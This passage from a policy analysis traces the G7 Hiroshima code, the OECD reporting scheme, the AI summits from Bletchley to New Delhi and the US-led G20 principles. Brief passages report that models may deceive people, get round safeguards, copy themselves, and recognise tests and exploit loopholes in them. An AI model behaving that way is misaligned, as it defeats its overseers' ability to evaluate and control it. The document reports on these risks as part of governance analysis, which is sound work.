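- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws
- harm to health or safety, including through control of physical systems or interference with critical infrastructure
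- models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy or other law
- disinformation and other threats to democratic values and human rights
- a chain reaction that could affect a whole city, field of activity or community

The list is longer and more specific than the examples in the 2019 annex. A company could draw up a test plan from it, and an outsider could ask whether the company had covered each item. But developers need to attend to these risks only "as appropriate", and the code doesn't define a passing result, so a company that finds its model can help someone build a weapon must decide for itself whether the result is bad enough to stop the release.

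The G7 set an outer limit, under which organisations should not develop or deploy systems in ways that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose "substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". In the guiding principles, the limit also covers systems that "enable criminal misuse", but the code replaces "enable" with "promote". This makes the code's limit considerably narrower, because many systems could enable a crime that their makers would never promote.

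The code also makes Action 3, on public reporting, more concrete. The guiding principle is to publish "meaningful information" about every significant new release. The code lists what to report: the developer's evaluations, the system's capabilities and important limits, its effects on safety and society, and red-teaming results. The red-teaming results are the most demanding of these, since competitors and attackers may learn from them where a model is weak.

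### The other actions

After release, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse (action 2). The G7 suggested paying outsiders who find flaws and report them responsibly. Under action 4, developers should "work towards" sharing information about incidents, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards with each other and with governments, researchers and civil society. The G7 set no deadline for reporting an incident and named no body to receive the reports, so two companies could handle the same failure differently and both say they were following the code.

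Under action 5, developers should adopt risk management policies, disclose them, update them and train their staff to follow them. Action 6 covers security, above all for model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has in effect copied the model, so developers should limit access to them and look for threats from insiders as well as hackers.

Action 7 concerns provenance, meaning evidence of where content came from. Where technically feasible, developers should use watermarks or similar techniques so that people can recognise AI-generated content. The provenance data should identify the service or model but need not identify the user.

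The last four actions are broader. Developers should give priority to research on reducing risks and to uses of AI in areas such as climate, health and education. The G7 also encouraged them to help write international technical standards, manage the quality of their training data, and protect personal data and intellectual property. The code is weaker than the guiding principles on the transparency of training data. The G7 wrote in the principles that "appropriate transparency of training datasets should also be supported", but wrote in the code only that appropriate measures "could include" transparency.

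### How the reporting scheme works

The G7 promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring its use. In March 2024, G7 ministers meeting in Trento, Italy, asked the OECD to work out a monitoring method, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD piloted a reporting scheme that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025, calling it the first global framework for companies to report on their efforts towards safe, secure and trustworthy AI (OECD, 2025).

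The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a review by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The sections followed the code fairly closely and covered identifying risks, information security, public reporting, internal governance, provenance, safety research and uses of AI that benefit society. Companies answered in their own words, at any length, and the OECD published the answers in full.

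Organisations may take part only if they have a base in an OECD country, in a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group) or in a jurisdiction that adheres to the OECD Recommendation. The Hiroshima process also has a Friends Group of 57 countries and one region that support its aims. Bogen and colleagues found that the eligibility rule excluded organisations based in 13 of the countries in this group, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates.

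As of late November 2026, the OECD had listed 25 reports for 2025 and 35 for 2026. Sixteen organisations seem to have reported in both years, so about 44 have taken part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. The list has no reports from Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer. It does include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a preparatory school in South Korea.

This mixture is partly deliberate. In May 2026 the OECD (2026) released version 2.0, which has a simpler form and separate paths for model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). It also updated the questions to cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Ten French organisations reported in 2026, after none in 2025, probably because France held the G7 presidency and promoted the scheme. The OECD named 55 organisations that had pledged to use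 the new version, and about 20 of them had a 2026 report on the list by late November. Mistral AI, a French developer of large models, had pledged but not yet reported.

Version 2.0 should make the scheme more useful to small businesses, and the OECD (2026) press release says that it reaches "beyond large model developers". But the G7 wrote the code for the makers of the most advanced systems, so the growing number of reports is a poor measure of whether those companies have become more open.

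### What the reports show, and what nobody checks

The OECD's September 2025 working paper, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, analysed the first 20 submissions. The OECD staff's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes wide use of red-teaming and AI-assisted testing. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, which trigger extra safeguards once a model can do certain things. Larger companies tended to focus on risks to society. Watermarking and similar tools were much less common, and most companies relied on user policies and interface design to disclose that they were using AI.

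The OECD (2025) announced these findings by saying that leading developers "are taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The evidence is the developers' own reports. According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that a participant is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do "not assess or verify the substance of submissions". A listing is neither an endorsement nor a certificate that a company complies with the code.

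The OECD may remove a company from the web page that lists it if the company acts inconsistently with its report or gives information it does not believe to be true. Removal would be the only penalty. OECD staff don't check the reports, so the evidence would probably have to come from a journalist, a regulator or an employee.

Bogen and colleagues read 24 reports from the first round and found most of them "high-level and difficult to verify". The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and some covered a whole company while others also dealt with particular models. Many companies did not separate their current practices from their plans. They described their red-teaming but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show how well it worked. Some of the large model developers, which had the most staff and faced the most scrutiny, mainly referred readers to their other publications.

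These gaps undermine one of the scheme's main aims, which Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework* (2025) describes as "transparency and comparability of risk mitigation measures". The reports have made some practices more visible, but it is still hard to tell which of two companies manages risk better.

### Is a voluntary code worth having?

In 2023, Forrester called the G7 texts long on good intentions, short on detail and only a small step beyond the OECD's principles. The G7 Research Group contrasted the code's strong statements with its "relatively weak" binding language. Both were right that a developer can ignore the code without penalty. The code uses "as appropriate", "where appropriate" and similar phrases more than a dozen times.

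The charge of vagueness is less convincing for action 1. The request that developers test whether their models can copy themselves is fairly precise, and nothing in the 2019 text is nearly as specific. Action 1 is vague mostly about what should happen after a bad result.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa defend the package mainly as an agreement among governments. They call it the first set of AI policies that the G7's democratic leaders had agreed on, and a promising sign that countries could align their approaches. This is a reasonable defence of a stopgap, since countries that already use the same list of risks may find it easier to write compatible laws, but it is weaker if those laws don't follow.

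Companies also told the OECD that writing a report had helped their technical, legal and executive teams clarify who was responsible for what. Bogen and colleagues add that business customers could use the reports to choose suppliers, and suggest that governments could consider them when buying AI. They disclose that Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and that one co-author has since joined Amazon's cloud business. These benefits are plausible and don't depend on legal force. But the OECD staff's claim that transparency was "becoming a norm, not an exception" is hard to accept when several major developers have never filed a report.

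Participants strongly oppose any ranking of the reports, arguing that it would punish honesty. They have a point, since a company that admits a weakness could score worse than one that hides it. But without some comparison or outside audit, a careful company gains little over a careless one that writes a good report.

### Kananaskis to Evian

By the time companies filed their first reports in 2025, the G7's priorities had changed. In June, at Kananaskis, Canada, G7 leaders (2025) issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity", mostly about helping governments and small businesses adopt AI. Kraus pointed out that the word "safety" never appears in it. The word "safe" appears once, in the title of an earlier plan. The leaders mentioned the Hiroshima process, but as a way to "grow business and consumer confidence" in AI.

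In 2023 the G7 wanted developers to find out what their models could do before releasing them. At Kananaskis, its leaders also hoped this work would persuade more businesses to use AI. This second aim is compatible with the first, but it doesn't require anyone to delay a release.

Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, regretted that frontier AI safety was almost absent. They proposed joint research on evaluating models and a co-ordinated disclosure process for companies, based on the existing code. Kraus blames the change partly on the Trump administration but notes that France had opposed binding rules for general-purpose models since late 2023, before Trump's re-election. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, reports that G7 members have since averaged 91 percent for keeping their Kananaskis promises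 on AI and digital matters, with the United States at 84 percent. Because so many of those promises concerned adoption, the scores are weak evidence of developers' conduct.

| G7 text | On the Hiroshima process | The AI it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct, October 2023 | Sets out the eleven actions | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" |
| Leaders, Kananaskis, June 2025 | "leverage the outcomes" | "secure, responsible, and trustworthy" |
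| Ministers, Montreal, December 2025 | "recognize the role" of the reporting scheme | "secure, responsible and trustworthy" |
| Ministers, Paris, May 2026 | "acknowledge" the process; "commend" the revised reporting scheme | "secure, responsible and trustworthy" |
| Leaders' growth statement, Evian, June 2026 | No mention | No such phrase |

Michael Kratsios represented the United States in Montreal, according to a photo caption published by the Bulgarian news agency BTA (2025). In the meeting's declaration, the G7 ministers (2025) credited the reporting scheme with reinforcing accountability through "voluntary actions by AI providers". They also favoured "sector-specific and risk-based approaches" to building trust in AI. Both ideas reappeared at Chapel Hill nine months later, so the Americans were not presenting the G20 with entirely new ideas.

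In Paris, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026) returned to some of the risks in action 1, recognising that malicious actors might misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They wanted "a pro-innovation approach to addressing these risks". They called the reporting scheme a "key" platform for making companies' risk assessments more coherent, but did not ask developers to do anything new.

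G7 leaders were more worried about frontier AI at Evian, France, in June 2026 than they had been at Kananaskis, but they mostly dealt with it outside the Hiroshima process. Their *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss AI's risks and opportunities, and asked a group of cyber experts to share information about frontier models.

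Access to American models was the more urgent subject. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that on 12 June, days before the summit, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two frontier models on national security grounds, and that the company shut them down worldwide. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind then joined the leaders for a working session. The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models, according to *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (techpartner.news, 2026). Bitter also quotes an agreement at Evian on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, which is close to the purpose of action 1.

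The Hiroshima process is still active, and the United States has not withdrawn from it. The Paris declaration records no American dissent, and American companies continue to file reports. But American support is narrower than it was under Biden. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 attacked "vague 'codes of conduct' that promote cultural agendas", a phrase Kraus links to the code's passages on misinformation, diversity and climate change. The administration has since been willing to back voluntary reporting while making its own decisions about the most powerful models. In July 2026 it was reviewing a proposal for an American body to vet those models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, which will give it considerable influence over how much attention the process receives.

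## The AI summit declarations, 2023 to 2026: from safety to adoption

While the G7 was drafting its code for developers, the United Kingdom was preparing the first of a separate series of AI summits. Governments met at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. At the first summit, they warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. At the fourth, three times as many countries backed a declaration that does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Most of the shift towards adoption therefore happened before Chapel Hill, much of it at the summits hosted by France and India.

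### Bletchley Park, November 2023

At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that "particular safety risks" arise from frontier AI. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) identifies two main dangers, deliberate misuse and developers' failure to control a model that doesn't behave as humans intended. The governments were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about AI making disinformation worse. They saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" and admitted that frontier AI's capabilities were poorly understood and hard to predict.

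In the declaration, governments "affirm" that the companies building frontier models have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which they should meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". Governments only "encourage" these companies to be transparent and accountable about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce dangerous capabilities, and they name no one to check those plans.

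The governments used "resolve" four times in their own commitments, a firmer word than the "aim to" of the Carolina Principles. They resolved to identify and understand frontier risks and "as appropriate act" on them. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and risk-based policies in each country, which could differ with national circumstances. They also resolved to support an international network of safety research and expected to meet again in 2024.

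The declaration lists countries as "represented" rather than as signatories, but the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the countries attending agreed to it. New Zealand joined a year later. The original list includes 15 of the G20's 19 member countries, among them the United States and China. Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa were missing. The summit's main political achievement was probably getting the United States and China to accept the same sentence about catastrophic harm.

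China's part in the follow-up was smaller. On the second day, ten countries and the European Union met the heads of companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI to discuss testing models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China among those countries.

Even at Bletchley, the first safety summit, governments wrote about more than safety. They agreed that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation that maximises the benefits of AI and "takes into account the risks". Most of that wording comes from the G20 leaders' declaration of two months earlier, as does much of a list of issues that includes human rights, fairness and accountability. The Bletchley declaration added a new and much graver warning about frontier models.

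### Seoul, May 2024

The Seoul summit produced separate texts from leaders, ministers and companies. The group that had attended the testing session at Bletchley, ten countries and the European Union, adopted the leaders' declaration. A day later, 27 countries and the European Union backed the ministers' statement. China and Brazil, which had both backed the Bletchley Declaration, supported neither text, according to the lists in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

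The leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", so safety was now one of three priorities. But they also made the safety work more practical by supporting AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test models and study their risks. They hoped to link these institutes in a network. In an annex on safety science, they suggested the institutes could share information about models, monitor incidents and build evaluations together. They also backed the G7's code of conduct and welcomed the OECD's revised principles.

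The ministers' statement describes the dangers of AI more specifically than any of the governments' other summit texts. Ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. They said the same of a model able or inclined to evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards or copying itself without permission. They accepted a role for governments in setting frameworks to manage such risks and in promoting "credible external evaluations" of frontier models.

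The ministers also wrote that they "plan to" work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a press release from the UK government, which partnered with the host, described 27 nations as committing to work together on thresholds. The ministers' own wording is weaker than that, and the statement from the next summit, in Paris, contains no such proposals. Companies went further than governments on thresholds.

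### What a risk threshold is

A risk threshold is a limit that a developer sets in advance, beyond which it would consider the danger from a model intolerable. On the first day of the Seoul summit, 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments had arranged. Each company promised to publish a safety framework on severe risks before the Paris summit. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an unofficial copy of the full text, sets out the steps a company would take.

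1. **Assess the risks.** The company studies what the model can do, how people might foreseeably misuse it and how well its safeguards work. It does so before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. **Set the threshold.** It decides which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, explains how it reached that decision and gives specific examples. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate".
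3. **Check the model against it.** The company monitors how close the model is to the threshold as well as whether it has crossed it.
4. **Add safeguards.** It might change the model's behaviour, or tighten security so that nobody can steal the weights.
5. **Decide whether to go on.** The company develops and deploys the model further only if it judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold.

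The strongest promise in the summit series comes in the last step, where companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold.

Suppose a company decides it would be intolerable for its model to guide an untrained person through making a dangerous virus. Its testers find that an early version gives useful instructions, so the company trains the model to refuse, adds a filter to catch such requests and tests again. If the testers can still get the instructions, the company has to delay release while it looks for better safeguards, and stop developing the model if it can't find any. The promise covers development as well as release because someone could steal an unreleased model, or the company's own staff could misuse it.

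The Seoul commitments fill the largest gap in the G7 code, which leaves open whether a bad test result should stop a release. A developer must choose the standard beforehand and accept a consequence for failing it. The commitments also repeat several practices from the G7 code, including red-teaming, protection of model weights and rewards for outsiders who find flaws.

They also have obvious weaknesses. The company chooses the threshold, runs the tests and makes the final decision, so a cautious firm and a reckless one could both keep the promise while accepting very different levels of danger. The definitions allow companies to base thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people will use a model, so outsiders may struggle to compare thresholds between firms. Companies may also change their approach as the science develops, if they explain the change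 publicly. They can withhold details that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, though they should still share these with trusted parties such as their home governments.

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) collects reactions from the day of the announcement, many of them from companies that had just signed. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who chairs the summits' scientific report, welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would have to accompany it. That seems right, since a company under pressure from competitors has an incentive to set a high threshold for halting its own models.

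The commitments still drew a wide range of signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Zhipu.ai from China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 in all, including the chipmaker Nvidia.

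### Paris, February 2025

France, which co-chaired the next meeting with India, called it the AI Action Summit and gave it a much broader agenda. The priorities in the summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) include narrowing digital divides, helping innovation to thrive, avoiding market concentration, shaping the future of work and making AI environmentally sustainable. Another priority combines keeping AI "safe, secure and trustworthy" with making it open, inclusive, transparent and ethical.

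The statement covers safety in one short paragraph. The signatories "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep addressing AI's risks to information integrity and to continue working on transparency. The statement does not mention frontier AI, catastrophic harm, biological weapons, loss of control or the special responsibility of developers. "Note" is a particularly weak verb for the Seoul commitments because the deadline for companies to publish their safety frameworks had just arrived.

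Follow-up in Paris was mostly on subjects other than safety. Nine countries founded a platform for AI projects in the public interest. Governments welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency, and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They also reaffirmed a commitment to start a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance at the United Nations.

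The Élysée's list of signatories contains 57 countries, excluding a duplicate entry for Estonia, along with international bodies, research institutes, campaign groups and the AI company Hugging Face. Press counts are slightly higher, with 60 national governments in the Law Gazette and 61 nations in The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026). China and India signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. Four other countries from Bletchley (Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye) are also missing. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says several countries from the Bletchley process refused to sign, though absence from the list doesn't prove a refusal.

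Twycross (2025), a British minister, wrote to a member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the declaration but had not signed because it thought the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and failed to address "harder questions around national security". On the day of the declaration, Downing Street said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security" and denied following the American lead, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). The UK signed other agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

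The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reports that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, found it "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with. In a footnote, the French limited their statement to civilian uses of AI and explained that earlier summits, which included Britain's own at Bletchley, had done the same. But civilian models can threaten national security, for example by helping hackers, and governments had written about that at some length at Bletchley. On this reading, Britain's complaint was that the Paris statement left out too much of what the Bletchley summit had covered.

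The United States declined to explain its refusal, according to the Law Gazette. The best indication of its thinking is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, and warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also asked for international rules that foster AI "rather than strangles it", according to the full transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU* quotes him as saying that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". He added that not all safety concerns "go out the window", as The Daily Signal's *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) notes.

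The statement hardly dealt with safety, so strictness on that subject is not a good explanation for the United States' refusal to sign. RUSI mentions widespread speculation that the administration disliked the language on diversity and inclusion. The passage on the United Nations is another possible reason. When the UN later approved the scientific panel, the United States voted against it, and an American diplomat, Lauren Lovelace, called it "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* adds that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour.

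Supporters of the earlier summits were unhappy for the opposite reason. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged countries not to sign, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity", according to CSIS's *France’s AI Action Summit*. The change they objected to began before Vance's speech. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) shows that EU governments had the statement ready for adoption on 7 February, four days before he spoke. The Trump administration, then less than three weeks in office, could have influenced the final wording, but France had planned a broader summit well before that.

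### New Delhi, February 2026

India made the fourth summit much larger and focused it more on development. The summit admitted 300,000 people, and Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) describes it as "more of a tradeshow than a policy conference".

The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) has seven themes, including access to AI resources, economic growth, science, skills and energy efficiency. Governments wrote that "wide-scale adoption" of AI could drive economic and social development, and they wanted successful uses to spread between sectors and countries. A country with few data centres and little access to advanced models may worry more about having no AI system to use than about losing control of a frontier one. Brookings attributes much of the change in the summits to this fear of exclusion.

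The theme closest to safety is "Secure and Trusted AI", and one sentence in it seems to echo Bletchley. In 2023 governments said it was "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "potential risks". In New Delhi they wrote that deepening their understanding of "potential security aspects remains important". The new wording drops the mention of risk and the urgency. "Security" may cover some of the old concerns, such as cyberattacks, but it poorly describes the problem of a model deceiving its developers.

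Governments also changed what they expected from companies. The declaration recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation while promoting the public interest". It does not mention the responsibility of frontier developers, the Seoul commitments, accountability or transparency. It recognises a Trusted AI Commons, a collection of tools, benchmarks and advice that anyone may use. Developers may find this helpful for testing their models, but the declaration does not call for such testing.

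The declaration uses weak verbs throughout, even on adoption. Governments "take note of" a charter on spreading access to AI, a platform for sharing successful uses, a network of scientific institutions and several other projects. Because the phrase is neutral, a government could endorse the whole declaration without supporting any of them. Almost all of these projects are voluntary by their own description, and the declaration has no targets or deadlines. Dawn reported criticism that it was too generic to protect the public.

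The copy of the New Delhi Declaration on an Indian embassy's website lists 87 countries, the European Union and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development, as endorsers. The total rose as more endorsements arrived, from 88 in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) to 91 in the Brookings article the following month. The United States, the United Kingdom, China and Russia are on the list. The United States and China backed the same text at only two of the four summits, Bletchley and New Delhi.

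The declaration changed more than American policy did between Paris and New Delhi, although the American signature looks like a reversal. The New Delhi text includes respect for "national sovereignty" and omits the UN panel and gender equality, both of which were in the Paris statement. The administration was still hostile to international control, and Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, told delegates that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules and new institutions. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, also saw the declaration's emphasis on innovation and voluntary measures as close to the administration's position.

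Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its reasons for refusing to sign in Paris. The New Delhi declaration does not discuss national security and is no clearer on global governance than the French text. Perhaps the British government was less willing to refuse a second time, especially without the United States.

### How much had changed before Chapel Hill

| Text | Countries | G20 countries, out of 19 | Wording on safety or security | Main follow-up |
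|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 | 15 | "resolve" to cooperate on frontier risks | Research network; further summits |
| Seoul leaders, 2024 | 10 | 9 | "support" safety institutes | Network of institutes |
| Seoul ministers, 2024 | 27 | 14 | "plan" to identify thresholds | Proposals due before Paris |
| Paris, 2025 | 57 | 13 | "note" the earlier commitments | UN panel; work on energy and jobs |
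| New Delhi, 2026 | 87 | 16 | "recognize the importance of security" | Voluntary platforms and guides |

*The European Union also backed every text. Country totals follow the lists cited above and leave out later additions.*

Attention to safety fell most between the Seoul and Paris summits. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers described models that might deceive people or copy themselves. Nine months later in Paris, governments gave safety a paragraph that only noted earlier promises. The New Delhi declaration dropped the word "safety". The Carolina Principles also left it out in September 2026, by which time 16 of the 19 G20 countries had endorsed an AI declaration without it.

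The United States encouraged this change but did not cause it alone. It refused to sign in Paris, but India chose the themes for New Delhi. Many of the governments that signed wanted cheaper access to AI, better skills and a share of the economic gains. These are reasonable aims, and governments could have pursued them while keeping the passages on frontier risk, as ministers did in Seoul.

Other forums changed more slowly. Safety was still on the G20 leaders' list of issues in Johannesburg, and the G7's digital ministers returned to the misuse of AI three months after New Delhi. So the Carolina Principles were closer to the recent summit declarations than to the G20's own last statement on AI. The New Delhi declaration gives governments very little advice on regulation. It supports policies that enable innovation, but it does not ask countries to rely on existing sector-specific regulation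 or set up regulatory sandboxes.

### The International AI Safety Report

The summits' most lasting scientific product is the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the promise at Bletchley to build a shared understanding of the risks. Its writers published an interim version before the Seoul summit, a first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its advisory panel. The panel gives technical advice, but the writers decide what to publish. They make no policy recommendations.

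The second edition is narrower than the first. It concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's scientific panel. It covers misuse, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as changes to jobs. This brings the report closer to the Bletchley agenda, while the declarations have moved away from it.

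Some of the findings bear directly on the Seoul commitments. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. But Bengio and colleagues also found that reliable testing before release had become harder, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Developers rely on such tests to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, so if a model behaves well in the test and differently afterwards, its developer may sincerely but wrongly believe that it is below the threshold.

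Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. In his 2019 speech in Paris, Kratsios had warned only about acting too early.

Political support for the report is uneven. China, India, the European Union and the United Kingdom nominated members of the 2026 advisory panel. The United States backed the first edition but not the second. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword that "safety and security remain critical priorities", and Bengio presented the findings in New Delhi. The summit declaration endorsed that week doesn't mention the report.

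Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027. Brookings reports that the American safety institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, still convenes the international network of such institutes, so some of the technical work begun after Bletchley has continued.

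## How a US proposal became a G20 text, 2025 to September 2026

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, without a vote. The United States had led the work, more than 120 countries co-sponsored the text, and its title referred to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The Assembly encouraged governments to manage risks throughout a system's life and called for an end to the use of systems that could not comply with human rights law. Two and a half years later, the United States brought the G20 a set of principles that does not contain the words "AI" or "safety".

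The Biden administration also cared about growth. The resolution's title begins "Seizing the opportunities", and much of the text concerns economic development. But the administration presented safety as a condition for those opportunities, and Trump's officials openly set out to change that emphasis.

### From safety to "opportunity"

In New Delhi in February 2026, Michael Kratsios told delegates that Vice President Vance had gone to Paris a year earlier to refocus the conversation on AI "from safety to opportunity". This confirms that the shift was deliberate, which would otherwise have to be inferred from the American refusal to sign the Paris statement.

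After Paris, the administration focused on deals with individual countries. In July 2025, Trump signed an order to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology. A month later, Kratsios offered those packages to ministers from around the Pacific and said he hoped AI would be "a powerful tool for bilateral diplomacy" (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*).

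This preference helps explain his New Delhi speech, in which Kratsios rejected global governance of AI outright but made several offers to the governments attending. Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026* lists volunteer experts to help put AI into public services, new financing for infrastructure in developing countries and a partnership with India. The administration opposed international bodies and common rules, but it very much wanted other countries to buy American systems, and competition with China made this more urgent. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, told Reuters that the administration wanted the rest of the world to stay "within the American tech ecosystem".

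At the G7 ministers' meeting in Montreal in December 2025, Kratsios warned against "undue regulatory burdens" but also said that "the benefits of AI will not be fully realized by complete de-regulation", as Fox News reported. This was more moderate than much of what American officials and their guests said at Chapel Hill.

### The plan for the American year

The United States took over the G20 presidency on 1 December 2025. *United States Assumes Presidency of the Group of 20* (US Department of State, 2025) lists three themes: limiting regulatory burdens, securing affordable energy and pioneering new technologies. On 3 December, in *America Welcomes a New G20*, Secretary of State Rubio (2025) wrote of "removing" regulatory burdens rather than limiting them. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, climate change, debt, development and inequality were off the agenda.

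Four working groups (trade, growth and deregulation, energy, and innovation) were to carry out the plan. The Innovation Working Group handled AI. According to the US government's *Working Groups* page, the group would look for "shared principles that foster sovereign policy frameworks to promote innovation" and also cover standards, supply chains and skilled workforces.

Much of this brief carried over into the September 2026 documents. Standards, supply chains and workforce skills each became a pillar of the Chapel Hill statement, in which G20 ministers also aimed to build "our own sovereign policy frameworks" informed by the Carolina Principles. The brief called for stronger public support for new technologies, and ministers later agreed to encourage their use "by building trust" through education and training. The hosts' brief did not include safety or risk, so it was narrower than the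 G20 leaders' November 2025 list of AI issues, which still included safety and accountability.

The finance officials' working group had "deregulation" in its name, but the word appears in neither the innovation brief nor the Carolina Principles. Ministers wrote about reducing "unnecessary barriers" and "administrative burden" instead. Perhaps the hosts expected the stronger word to cause trouble in a group that included the European Union, or thought of deregulation and innovation as separate subjects.

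### Months of drafting, then two days in Chapel Hill

The sherpas first met in Washington in mid-December 2025. The working group then spent several months finalising the Carolina Principles, according to Kratsios's opening speech to ministers at Chapel Hill on 1 September 2026. *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (Gökkoyun, 2026), a Turkish-language report for the Anadolu news agency, gives the fullest account of that part of the speech.

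He also said that adopting the principles required countries only to accept that they had common aims and could share principles for pursuing them, not to harmonise their legal systems or standardise their regulators. The administration could reject global governance in February and sponsor a global text in September because the text leaves each government to write its own rules.

That afternoon Kratsios told reporters that China had signed the principles, but he did not give them a copy, according to Rozen and Whittington of Reuters. The official announcement of consensus came a day later. So the working group had probably settled the wording before the ministers arrived, and the speeches at Chapel Hill probably had little influence on it. The longer Chapel Hill statement may have taken more work at the end, since Lutnick said that statement had needed "an enormous amount of work".

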